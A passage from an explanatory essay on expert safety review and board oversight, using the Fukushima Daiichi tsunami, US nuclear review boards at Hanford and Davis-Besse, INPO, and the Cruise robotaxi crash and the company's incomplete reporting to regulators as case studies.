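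The National Research Council found TEPCO's lack of urgency "puzzling", because the company had acted quickly on other hazards. After a 2007 earthquake shook another of its plants, TEPCO equipped Fukushima Daiichi with an earthquake-resistant emergency centre and a firefighting system that could also pump water into the reactors, and both proved useful in 2011.

Sources disagree about how far TEPCO's leaders overruled their staff. CNIC, an anti-nuclear group, accuses them in *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?* of rejecting measures that the company's executive committee had already approved. The High Court found that the committee had never made a decision about tsunamis.

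### Why the backups failed together

Fukushima Daiichi had 13 emergency diesel generators, but that number was less reassuring than it sounds. To see why, suppose a plant has two generators and each fails to start once in every 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 attempts (0.01 × 0.01).

Now suppose that a tenth of failures have a common cause, such as contaminated fuel. Both generators fail from a common cause 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of the time, and separate failures add 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.00008. The plant now loses both about once in 925 times, nearly eleven times as often as before. If a flood reaches both generators, the plant loses both every time.

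Adding generators barely helps if they share the same weakness:

| Assumption | Chance that all of 2 fail | Chance that all of 13 fail |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10²⁶ |
| A tenth of failures affect every generator | 1 in 925 | 1 in 1,000 |
| A flood reaches every generator | Certain | Certain |

The flood at Fukushima Daiichi disabled 12 of the 13 generators. Most of them were in basements, and the buildings' openings near ground level were not watertight. The pumps that supplied seawater for cooling stood only 4 metres above the reference level. Water also ruined batteries and distribution panels, so even an undamaged generator could be useless. The only generator still working was an air-cooled one at Unit 6, on the higher ground, whose distribution panel had stayed dry. Workers used it to cool both Unit 5 and Unit 6, and neither melted down.

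The earthquake that caused the tsunami had also cut every outside power line, so the plant was relying on its generators when the water flooded them. Because one event caused both failures, multiplying the chance of a power cut by the chance of generator failure would have badly underestimated the risk. A director who knew nothing about earthquakes could have found this weakness by asking what single event would disable every generator.

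### Onagawa

Tohoku Electric Power Company's Onagawa plant was about 80 kilometres from the earthquake's epicentre, roughly half as far as Fukushima Daiichi. The tsunami there was also about 13 metres high, but the main buildings stood at 14.8 metres. The ground sank by about a metre during the earthquake, leaving a margin of less than a metre. All three reactors shut down safely, although only one of five outside power lines survived and the flood disabled two generators by reaching their cooling pumps.

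Popular accounts credit the site's height to Yanosuke Hirai, a civil engineer and power company executive who is said to have insisted on it against colleagues who wanted to build lower. The decision is better documented than Hirai's part in it. Synolakis and Kânoğlu attribute it to an in-house committee that began work in 1968. The committee interviewed local people and concluded from the tsunamis of 1896 and 1933 that the likely maximum was about 3 metres. But it also considered the tsunamis of 869 and 1611, whose local heights it did not know, and it chose 14.8 metres. Hirai may well have persuaded the committee, but popular accounts are not strong enough evidence that he held out alone against everyone else.

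Tohoku Electric built higher because it knew little about the older tsunamis, while TEPCO responded to similar ignorance with more research. The comparison is a little unfair to Muto, because choosing a higher site before construction is far cheaper than protecting an existing plant. Tohoku Electric was also not always the more cautious company. According to the papers for Muto's June 2008 meeting, it was planning to consult experts on its view that it did not have to design for the earthquake in the 2002 assessment.

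The Tokai Daini plant, about 100 kilometres south of Fukushima Daiichi, is a better example of a late improvement. Its owner finished a 6.1-metre wall around the seawater pumps two days before the tsunami, which reached 5.4 metres there. The plant lost one of its three generators and used the others to cool the reactor.

### Courts and foreseeability

The Japanese government's inquiry and a separate one for parliament criticised TEPCO for being unprepared. Judges have disagreed about whether its executives were personally to blame.

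In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered Katsumata, Muto, Takekuro and another former president, Masataka Shimizu, to pay TEPCO 13.32 trillion yen, or $97 billion (Fortune, 2022). Shareholders had sued on the company's behalf. The court found that the four could have recognised the danger and should have ordered protection promptly, which would very probably have prevented the accident. It also found a fifth director at fault but not liable, because that director's failure began only in about July 2010, when it was probably too late to prevent the accident.

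The Tokyo High Court reversed the order on June 6, 2025. Directors in Japan owe their company a duty of care, so shareholders do not have to prove bad faith as they would in Delaware. But the High Court reasoned that directors had to act only if the tsunami was foreseeable enough to require it, given both the scale of a nuclear disaster and the company's obligation to supply electricity. MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025) reports that the court concluded the long-term predictions were not "pressing data" that called for immediate measures. The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

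Three months earlier, the Supreme Court had made the criminal acquittals of Muto and Takekuro final. Katsumata, a third defendant, had died in October 2024. Public prosecutors had declined to bring charges, but a citizens' panel twice voted for them. Court-appointed lawyers then prosecuted the three men over 44 deaths during the evacuation and injuries from explosions at the plant.

The acquittals depended heavily on what those lawyers asked the courts to decide. They argued that TEPCO should have shut the plant down until it had adequate protection, not that it could have finished a sea wall in time. The judges therefore had to consider whether the executives knew enough to justify a shutdown. The two Fukushima plants together supplied electricity equal to about 23% of demand in TEPCO's area. The Supreme Court agreed with the lower courts that the 2002 assessment did not show a realistic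 possibility of a tsunami above 10 metres. In the commentary *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, criminal law professor 前田 (2025) considers this the expected result under Japan's established approach to negligence.

The defence had solid evidence. The body that produced the 2002 assessment had graded its confidence C, on a scale from A to D, both for where the earthquake might occur and for how likely it was. Disaster officials in the Cabinet Office doubted that the assessment justified spending public money, so they had a warning about its limits added before publication. Neither the regulator nor local governments had fully adopted it.

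Synolakis and Kânoğlu disagree. Planning for nuclear plants has to cover events that happen thousands of years apart, and a few centuries of records cannot show that a stretch of trench is safe. They argue that the best practice was to assume the largest known earthquake could happen anywhere along the coast. Other researchers had suggested in 2007 and 2008 that any trench of this type could produce a magnitude 9 earthquake.

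One Supreme Court judge, Koichi Kusano, agreed with the acquittals but wrote separately that TEPCO had a duty to report the 2008 estimate to the government promptly. The government could then have ordered better protection. Reactors had to stop for inspection at least every 13 months, and under such an order they could not have restarted without the added protection, so Kusano thought the reactors on the lower ground might all have been shut down when the tsunami came. It is uncertain whether the government would have given that order. Even so, TEPCO would have needed much less confidence in the estimate to report it than to close a power station.

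Japan's Supreme Court ruled in June 2022, by three votes to one, that the government was not liable to residents, according to JAIF, a nuclear industry group. Lower courts have largely followed that ruling. 张 (2026), in *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*, reports that in September 2026 the Osaka District Court ordered TEPCO to pay some evacuees about 90 million yen in total but rejected their claim against the government, reasoning that regulation would not have prevented the accident. In October, a Sendai High Court ruling in another residents' case also required TEPCO to pay. These awards do not show that TEPCO's directors should have foreseen the tsunami, because Japanese law requires nuclear operators to compensate victims regardless of fault.

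### Acting on a number that might be wrong

The courts considered whether the evidence was strong enough to hold executives liable. A board deciding what to build can act on much weaker evidence, especially if the precaution is cheap.

In 2004, TEPCO's consultants estimated that a 10-metre tsunami would reach Unit 4 slightly less than once in 100,000 years. If such a flood cost the company the 13.3 trillion yen that the District Court awarded, the expected loss would be about 130 million yen a year, roughly $1 million, which would not justify a huge sea wall. But geologists had suggested in 2001 that large tsunamis might strike this coast every 800 to 1,100 years. If a tsunami large enough to flood the plant came once in 1,000 years, the expected loss would be 100 times higher. Nobody could say in 2008 which rate was closer to the truth, and the 2004 estimate gave equal weight to two opposing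 views of where earthquakes could occur.

That uncertainty gave Muto good reason to study the matter further, but it did little to justify leaving the generators in the basement for three years in the meantime. The National Research Council lists measures that would have been less disruptive than rebuilding the harbour, such as sealing doorways, moving pumps, and putting spare generators and batteries on higher ground. It cautions that these might not have been enough in 2011, but says they could have reduced the damage and given operators more time. A director who had heard about the 15.7-metre estimate could have asked what TEPCO would do that year if the estimate were correct, and how much of that it could afford to do even if the estimate proved wrong.

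Directors would also have to trust that no one had falsified the figures they received. In September 2026 the president and chair of Chubu Electric Power, Japan's third-largest utility, announced their resignations over manipulated earthquake safety data for two reactors, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026). Directors need someone outside the department to repeat the calculation, which is one use for an expert review board, because they can't detect such manipulation by reading the results more carefully.

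## Nuclear review boards with their own engineers

A review board is most likely to find a hazard the designers missed when its members understand the machine, can see the designers' test results and do not work for the designers. Two long-lived boards in American nuclear engineering fit this description, and each raised a danger that the designers had not resolved. But at Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio, acid ate almost through the lid of the pressure vessel even though several groups of experts were responsible for checking the plant.

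### Could a melting core get out?

Until 1975 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. An outside panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed the safety of each reactor that a company wanted to build. Congress wrote this role into law in 1957. The committee's members in the 1960s included David Okrent, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory, and Nunzio Palladino of Pennsylvania State University. They served part-time and could only advise.

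Designers treated the containment, the large sealed building around a reactor, as the final defence. If a pipe broke and the core lost its cooling water, an emergency system would supply more. If that system failed and the fuel melted, the containment would keep the radioactive material in. The AEC's 1962 rules on where companies could put reactors were partly based on this assumption, according to *Severe Accident Regulatory Decisions*, a history published by the AEC's successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

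The assumption was reasonable for small reactors, but by the mid-1960s companies were ordering much bigger reactors than anyone had run. Indian Point II, north of New York City, was to produce 916 megawatts of electricity, three times as much as the reactor already on the site. Radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel after a reactor shuts down, at roughly 1% of full power a few hours later. A reactor makes about three times as much heat as electricity, so the fuel at Indian Point II would still be producing around 27 megawatts of heat at that point, with no water to carry it away. Manufacturers had not enlarged their containments in proportion.

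The committee came to this problem through another one, the possibility that a reactor vessel would burst (Walker, 1992, *Containing the Atom*). In 1965 it was reviewing Dresden II, a reactor about 40 miles from Chicago, and Okrent asked what would happen if the steel vessel holding the core burst. A representative of General Electric, the manufacturer, suggested that the containment could withstand a partial break but not a complete one. The committee approved the plant because few people lived nearby, but it also wrote to the AEC asking for better inspection of vessels and for designs that could cope with a rupture. One industry representative complained that companies always had to prove things while the committee could "just think, opine". The AEC nevertheless proposed stricter criteria for making and inspecting vessels in 1967, and within a year the committee was satisfied that vessels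 had become much more reliable. The committee made less progress on getting designs that would survive a burst.

In 1966 one committee member predicted "a very easy time" with Dresden III, a copy of a reactor the committee had just approved. But in June members asked what a melted core would do to the plant, and neither General Electric nor the electricity company had a satisfactory answer. The fuel might melt through the vessel and then the concrete floor, or it might react with water and blow the containment open. The committee postponed its decisions on Dresden III and Indian Point II. General Electric then added a system for flooding the core. Westinghouse, which was designing Indian Point II, offered two such systems and a water-cooled "core catcher" beneath the vessel, though it did not consider the catcher proven.

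Reactor experts had long known that a core could melt, but the committee noticed that designers of larger reactors were still relying on a conclusion about small ones.

### A letter held back

By August 1966 the committee had drafted a strongly worded letter asking the AEC for more reliable emergency cooling and, within two years, well-developed ways for a reactor to withstand a melted core if the cooling failed. The AEC's commissioners asked the committee not to send it. They feared that the public would misunderstand the letter and that it would hurt the industry, and they offered to set up a task force instead. Some members protested, because they had approved the two reactors on the understanding that the letter would go out, but the committee gave way.

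In October, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards sent a milder request. In its *Report on Reactor Safety Research Program* (1966), the committee asked for prompt research on how large masses of molten fuel would interact with water and steam. It also asked manufacturers to study designs that could deal with a broken pipe followed by a failure of emergency cooling.

The task force, led by a former member of the committee, reported a year later. It considered a meltdown improbable but accepted that the containment might not hold if emergency cooling failed. Public safety therefore depended on emergency cooling, which engineers had barely tested. According to an NRC history, the AEC then moved money from cooling tests to a new type of reactor it was keen to develop, despite the committee's complaints.

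Researchers in Idaho finally ran preliminary tests in late 1970 and early 1971. They heated a model core electrically, let its water escape through a break and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the coolant, and about 90% of it ran out through the same break without reaching the core. The tests showed that engineers' methods of predicting such an accident were unreliable. They did not show that real systems would fail, because the model was only 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches for a real core, and differed from a power reactor in other ways. The AEC tried to keep the results quiet while it worked out a response, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971 it set interim limits that would force some plants to run at lower power.

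The NRC credits the committee and the task force with helping bring about the first full-scale study of reactor risk, which came out in 1975. Four years later, about half the fuel melted at Three Mile Island. The containment held, though containments did not fully hold in the later accident at Fukushima Daiichi.

Nobody seems to have added up the expense and delay that the committee's doubts caused. Manufacturers paid for extra cooling equipment, and a General Electric official complained of delays and confusion over contracts. The average time to process a construction permit rose from about a year in 1965 to more than 18 months in 1970. Most of that increase probably came from the regulator's workload, which grew by about 600% over those years while its staff grew by only about 50%. But the committee also got better emergency cooling into new reactors before anyone had built them. It might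 have learned sooner how doubtful emergency cooling was if it had sent its first letter.

### Mixing tanks at Hanford

The Hanford Site in Washington State has 177 underground tanks containing about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste from making nuclear weapons. Many of the tanks have leaked. The Department of Energy has been building a plant to treat the waste since 2000. The plant's pretreatment facility was to hold the waste in large vessels while preparing it for the next stage.

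The waste in the vessels must keep moving, or its solids will settle. The designers chose pulse jet mixers, which suck liquid into a tube and use compressed air to drive it out. These have no moving parts inside the vessel, which is an advantage because the rooms will become too radioactive for repair crews to enter. The designers assumed the jets would be strong enough, but nobody had used them on waste with so much solid material, according to Physics Today's *Construction resumes on Hanford nuclear waste treatment plant*.

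The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board reviews safety at the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons facilities. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026) explains that Congress created the board in 1988 because of concern about safety at the department, which both operates and regulates these facilities. The board has a full-time technical staff, including inspectors based at some of the sites. The department must answer the board's recommendations publicly but does not have to follow them.

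In January 2010 the board told the department that the mixers were too weak for the fastest-settling particles. Federal Register's *Pulse Jet Mixing at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (2010) gives the board's three worries about solids collecting at the bottom of a vessel:

- Plutonium or uranium among them could start a nuclear chain reaction.
- They could trap flammable gas.
- They could upset the instruments that measure the liquid level, which the mixers need in order to work properly.

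Much of the evidence came from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which had tested the mixers for the project. Its early tests predicted that some vessels would not mix adequately. The project team responded by relaxing the standard so that the jets only had to keep the bottom of the vessel clear, rather than lift all the solids off it. The team then ran more tests against the new standard, using artificial waste that the laboratory thought might mix more readily than real waste. There was also no sound method for predicting how a full-sized vessel would behave from tests in a small one.

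The board brought this into the open by sending the department written questions before a public hearing in October 2010, including a request to describe every open safety issue with the mixers. In its own answer, the department did not mention solids building up in the vessels, but it also passed on the laboratory's opinion, which described the changed standard and the doubts about the tests. A separate review team hired by the department had warned in July that the lack of tests at or near full scale was a large risk.

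Walter Tamosaitis, an engineer and manager for one of the contractors, had also objected. He lost his position at the plant in July 2010 after listing unresolved technical problems, and wrote to the board the same month. The board investigated and issued another recommendation in 2011, this time about pressure on people at the plant who raised safety concerns. His employer later paid $4.1 million to settle his lawsuit. A board outside the chain of command could give someone in his position a place to report concerns, even before it did any engineering work of its own.

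The formal recommendation on mixing followed in December 2010. The small tests had shown that the mixers could meet a reduced standard with simple materials. The board wanted large tests that would find the point at which the mixers stopped working, using artificial waste that covered the full range of the tanks' contents. It also wanted the project team to check its computer models against the results and to prove that operators could take representative samples. Operators cannot rule out a chain reaction if the heaviest particles are missing from the sample.

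### The price of stopping

The department stopped building the pretreatment facility in 2012 because of technical problems that posed major safety risks. *Hanford Waste Treatment Plant* (2020), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, put the facility's cost at $3.8 billion. Between the stoppage and late 2018, the department spent $752 million, mostly on preserving and maintaining the unfinished facility, and another $400 million on alternatives.

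It would be unfair to blame the board for all of this. The whole treatment plant was first estimated at $4.3 billion, and GAO reported that the estimate had already reached about $11 billion by 2006. GAO blamed the contractor, the department's management and technical difficulties. The larger mistake was building so much of the facility before testing the mixers properly. If the board had pressed for large tests several years earlier, it could have saved a good deal of money.

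Delay also creates a safety risk, because waste that is waiting for a safer plant stays in the tanks, several of which were more than 60 years old when the board made its recommendation. In 2013 the department proposed treating some of the waste without the pretreatment facility, and Hanford began doing this in October 2025, turning its less radioactive waste into glass.

*DNFSB Closes Out Recommendation on Hanford Vit Plant Mixing Issue* (Schneider and Nartker, 2014) reports that the board closed its recommendation in January 2014 while warning that safety issues remained. No one has run the vessels with real waste, so no one can say whether the mixers would have caused an accident. But the designers had not ruled one out, as their own laboratory had told them.

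### Dry acid at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse were repairing a cracked tube in the reactor's head, the steel lid of its pressure vessel, when the tube moved. The steel that should have held it in place was gone, leaving a hole about the size of a football beside the tube. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the head's carbon steel was normally 165 millimetres thick, but only 6.35 millimetres of stainless-steel lining remained at the bottom of the hole. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water and needed the kind of emergency system that had worried the Advisory Committee in 1966.

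Boric acid had caused the damage. Operators add it to the cooling water to help control the reaction. When a tube cracks, water seeps out onto the head and evaporates, leaving the acid behind. Wet boric acid can corrode carbon steel quickly, but dry crystals hardly affect the steel. The head ran at a little over 300°C, so engineers expected any leak to boil away at once and leave a harmless powder.

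That is roughly true of a tiny leak. A larger leak cools the steel around it as the water evaporates, just as sweat cools skin. The steel can become cool enough for concentrated liquid acid to sit on it, under a crust that looks dry from above. The belief about dry acid was therefore most misleading when a leak was getting worse. It also gave the staff little reason to clean the head thoroughly, and they could not see the metal without cleaning it.

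*Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* lists several warning signs: acid and fine particles of corroded metal clogged the filters of a radiation monitor, acid built up on air coolers, and there were large deposits on the head itself. The corroded particles should have been the most worrying, because they must have come from steel somewhere. But joints above the head had leaked for years, which gave the staff a familiar explanation for the acid. In 1990, plant engineers had proposed cutting larger openings in the structure around the head so that people could inspect and clean it, but managers kept postponing the work.

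The plant had a company nuclear review board, meant to give its owner, FirstEnergy, an independent view of safety. Such boards usually bring together senior company staff and outside advisers a few times a year, and they depend heavily on papers from the plant. The NRC also had inspectors on site, and in 2000 one of them was shown a picture, reproduced in GAO (2004), of rust and boric acid on the reactor head. GAO also found that the NRC considered FirstEnergy a good performer and so carried out fewer inspections and asked fewer questions. This reduced the chance that anyone would discover the rating was wrong.

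The NRC had one more chance in the autumn of 2001. Inspections at another plant had found dangerous cracks in the same type of tube, and the NRC wanted similar reactors checked by the end of the year. FirstEnergy asked to wait until it next refuelled. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor down, then agreed to let it run until February 16, 2002. The risk estimate they used was too low, according to GAO, but still exceeded the level the agency generally accepted. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million and acknowledged that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC in arguing for the delay.

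An NRC task force concluded that the damage had been preventable. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, which summarises its findings, blames the owner for not giving safety issues proper attention, and the NRC for failing to put together information it already had. It also says that the owner, the NRC and the industry failed to follow up on experience at other plants. That experience consisted of only two earlier cases of acid damage to a vessel head, both in 1987, but they were enough to show that acid on a hot head was not always harmless. Sam Collins, an NRC official, told Ideastream Public Media (2002), "You can't ever assume that you know it all."

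### Reviewers from rival companies

Davis-Besse also belonged to the industry's own peer review system. American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after Three Mile Island, and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States is a member. Teams that include staff from other companies visit each plant about every two years, watch people work, and give the plant a confidential grade. INPO also collects figures on equipment, power output and unplanned events so that companies can compare their reactors with others. If reviewers find a serious enough gap, they write an "area for improvement" (American Nuclear Society, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, 2026).

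INPO cannot close a plant, but it can put pressure on executives. Chief executives hear one another's grades at a private annual meeting, and a poor grade can raise a company's insurance costs. The sociologist Joseph Rees called the companies "hostages of each other" in a 1994 book of that name, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

INPO has also bypassed executives. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after operators were found sleeping on duty. INPO had been criticising the plant for years without much effect, and early in 1988 its president sent a scathing assessment that reached the owner's directors. The company's two top executives soon left. Boeing's and BP's directors rarely received such blunt expert judgements without their own managers being able to edit them.

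Some evidence suggests that INPO made plants safer, but it is weak. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and none by 2000. Reactors produced a little over half their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% from the early 2000s. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power*, a trade article, says INPO "played a key role" in making plants safer and more reliable. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's lobby group, also reports improving safety trends.

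INPO's effect is hard to isolate because much else changed. The NRC tightened its rules after the same accident, operators gained decades of experience, and competition in electricity markets gave many owners a stronger reason to keep their reactors running. Every American plant joined INPO, so researchers have no similar plants outside it for comparison. Peer pressure probably did help, because INPO worked directly on the everyday habits that cause unplanned shutdowns.

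But those figures are poor evidence about unmodelled failures. A reactor can run smoothly for years while its head corrodes, just as BP's refineries could report fewer injuries while the risk of an explosion grew. Peer reviewers tend to share the beliefs of the people they review. An experienced engineer visiting from another plant would probably have heard that boric acid on the head was dry and believed it too.

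### What made the difference

Expertise alone does not explain why the two boards succeeded where Davis-Besse's reviewers failed, because the NRC had far more specialists in 2002 than the Advisory Committee had part-time members in 1966. A large staff helped at Hanford, where the board had to follow years of test reports on a complicated plant. The committee managed without a large staff because its question was simpler and some members already knew the physics.

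Access to raw evidence seems to have mattered more. At Hanford the board got the views of the laboratory that had run the tests, as well as the project team's summary of them. At Davis-Besse the equivalent would have been to look at the metal with the deposits cleaned off. People had seen the deposits, but the reviewers above them mostly discussed the plant's interpretation of them. Even a board that suspects nothing could ask for the test results that led a team to change a standard, or for the date when someone last saw a critical part uncovered.

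Reviewers can be independent in their organisation and in their assumptions, and Davis-Besse's reviewers had at most one of these kinds of independence. The NRC was not part of FirstEnergy, but it shared the industry's belief about dry acid. The Advisory Committee was somewhat independent in both ways. Walker attributes this partly to its role, because the AEC's own staff had to worry about delaying licences, while the committee could ask awkward theoretical questions without having to decide anything. But the committee still relied on the AEC to act, and the withheld letter shows how a friendly request can weaken an adviser.

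Both boards also raised their concerns before operation, when designers could still add a pump or test a mixer. The reviewers at Davis-Besse had a running reactor, where a closer inspection could mean shutting down and losing income. That prospect makes people want stronger evidence before they inspect, even though they need the inspection to get it. Regular refuelling shutdowns offered a cheaper opportunity to inspect, but the plant wasted several of them.

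Three cases cannot prove which of these conditions is essential. The boards' successes may also be overstated, because nobody knows what would have happened if the designers had ignored them. Expert reviewers do seem to be best at finding hazards that someone has already partly recognised. The boards found a known danger that had grown with the size of reactors and a bad test result that a project team had set aside, so neither board had to imagine a completely new way for a machine to fail.

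### The Defense Board in 2026

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which questioned the Hanford mixers, is now much weaker. By law it should have five members, all respected experts in nuclear safety, and it needs three for a quorum. It lost its quorum in early 2025 when its former chair, Joyce Connery, retired. According to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025), Thomas Summers left that October, leaving Patricia Lee, whose term runs until October 2027, as the only member. The board still had one member in August 2026.

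Without a quorum, the board cannot issue formal recommendations like the one on mixing. GAO had warned that after a year without a quorum the board could offer essentially only nonbinding advice, The Spokesman-Review reported. The Department of Energy never had to follow formal recommendations, but it had to respond to them publicly, and that requirement gave the board most of its influence. The board's engineers are still working. Before leaving, Summers delegated some limited powers to senior officials, including the power to require reports from the department, according to Exchange Monitor.

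The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is also having trouble getting information. Neugeboren (2026), in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access to Nevada's nuclear site*, reports that the board's chair wrote to Congress in the summer, saying the board had been refused unredacted reports from top officials, schedules of highly hazardous activities and operational databases. In August a campaign appeal on nuclear-news, *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), complained more broadly that the Department of Energy was restricting the board and its resident inspectors at weapons sites including Los Alamos, where production of plutonium cores for warheads is increasing. The schedules may be the most serious loss, because inspectors who do not know when dangerous work will happen cannot arrange to watch it. Outside assessors at AI companies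 depend on similar permission to see what they are assessing.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards still exists, with up to 15 members, but its role is shrinking too. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to cut the committee's work to the minimum the law requires. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter in September asking the NRC's chairman what part the advisory committee had played in the 27 rule changes that followed.

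## The Cruise robotaxi: a learned system in an unplanned situation

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian whom another car had just thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, then drove about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries. General Motors (GM) owned about 79% of Cruise.

Engineers had specified how the aircraft, rigs and reactors in the earlier cases should behave, even where they misjudged the results. An automated car is partly a learned system, so nobody has written down everything it will do, and people can't list everything it will meet on a city street.

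### How an automated car decides what to do

An automated car's software repeats three steps many times a second:

1. Perception software uses cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to find nearby objects, classify them and track their movement.
2. Prediction software estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds.
3. Planning software chooses a path and speed that avoid the predicted paths.

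Developers usually train the perception software on large numbers of labelled examples. Cruise's prediction software was also a trained model, according to the engineering firm Exponent, whose analysis Cruise (2024) published as an appendix to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Engineers can't be sure how a learned system will handle an unusual case, such as a person tumbling off the roof of a car. Cruise's engineers wrote explicit rules for some decisions, including what to do after a collision.

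### The crash

The robotaxi and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When it changed, both set off towards a crosswalk on the far side of the intersection. A woman entered the crosswalk against the signal, passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan, because oncoming traffic blocked her way. Exponent reconstructed the timing:

| Seconds before or after the robotaxi hit her | Event |
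|---|---|
| 7.9 before | She steps into the crosswalk |
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph without braking |
| 0.78 before | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of the impact point |
| 0.25 before | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 after | It stops |
| 1.83 after | It moves off again, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 after | It stops for good |

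The robotaxi had tracked the woman and the Nissan accurately, and its predicted paths for them were consistent with a collision. But the planning software checked only whether either would cross the robotaxi's own path, not whether they would hit each other. After the Nissan struck her, the perception software tracked her only intermittently. The robotaxi finally braked because it detected an unidentified object in the road.

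Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian only by braking as soon as she landed in its lane, and thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It was much more critical of what the robotaxi did after the impact, because an attentive driver would have noticed the collision and would have found out what had happened before driving on.

### A rule that depended on knowing where she was

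Cruise's rules called for an emergency stop after some collisions and a stop in the outermost lane after less severe ones. The choice depended partly on where the car had been hit. The software determined this from its latest tracking data, but the car's body hid most of the woman from the relevant lidar sensors, which could detect only her raised leg. The software recorded a side impact although she was in front of the car, so it selected a stop in the outermost lane.

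The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there. But Cruise's map had the edge of the lane wrong, so the software looked for another place to stop. The car might have continued for up to 100 feet, but it stopped after 20 because the woman's body had made one wheel turn at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction.

Exponent found no broken part and no software fault that could have contributed. The car had followed a deliberate rule using bad information, so the learned software was not solely to blame. The rule was based on the assumption that after a less severe collision, a car is safest out of traffic. There was good reason to keep stopped cars out of traffic. Fortune (2024) reported that in June 2022 a bug had stopped about a dozen Cruise cars in one intersection, where they blocked traffic for hours. But pulling over is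 dangerous if someone is under the car, and the rule relied on the same tracking that had just lost the pedestrian.

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Koopman argues that the problems went beyond this rule. The robotaxi sped up by 8 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because its learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Koopman also thinks that the car should have treated a person stranded in the next lane as a sign of danger, and that it should have needed approval from Cruise's remote staff before moving again. Those staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already dragging her. Koopman's shorter *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging.

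Cruise's staff called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an impact, and Quinn Emanuel concluded that the accident would not have happened without the hit-and-run driver. These points are a reasonable defence of the first impact but a poor one of the dragging, because engineers can make a car stay stopped without predicting how a person will end up under it. A month later, Cruise had a software update that, by its own account, would have kept the robotaxi still.

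A director with no knowledge of machine learning could have asked what the car would do after hitting someone, and whether a person had to approve its next move. Hitting a pedestrian is the most obvious danger of a robotaxi, so these questions were easier to think of than one about a single sensor on the 737 MAX.

### What Cruise knew and what it told regulators

A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood along the car's path, and one of the remote staff later described seeing the woman on the hood and hearing bumps. Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that this information reached Cruise's leaders that night. At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, worked out from the car's data that it had moved with her underneath, and told a chat group of 77 colleagues. By about 7 a.m. senior leaders, including chief executive Kyle Vogt, had discussed it.

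Bad news therefore reached the top of Cruise much faster than it had at Boeing. Just after midday, safety and engineering staff asked whether the company should ground its fleet until it had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify this, given the fleet's overall record. Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case". The driverless cars stayed on California's roads for another three weeks.

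Meanwhile, Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with early news stories that blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. The staff who briefed officials on October 3 played a 45-second video and waited for questions. They did not volunteer that the car had dragged the woman.

| Authority | What happened on October 3 | How it found out about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator | The video kept freezing | Cruise sent the full video that afternoon |
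| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars | Most Cruise staff recalled playing the full video; the DMV said it ended at the first stop | Another agency told it |
| California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides | A Cruise employee telephoned and left out the dragging | Cruise sent the full video on October 19 |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | The video played properly | Officials saw the car move and asked about it |

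Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. A paralegal had prepared them with little supervision. The third report, on November 3, included it after GM urged Cruise to be complete.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm working for Cruise and GM, reviewed more than 205,000 documents and found insufficient evidence that anyone had meant to mislead regulators, but it did not interview the regulators. Cruise later accepted a harsher account and agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

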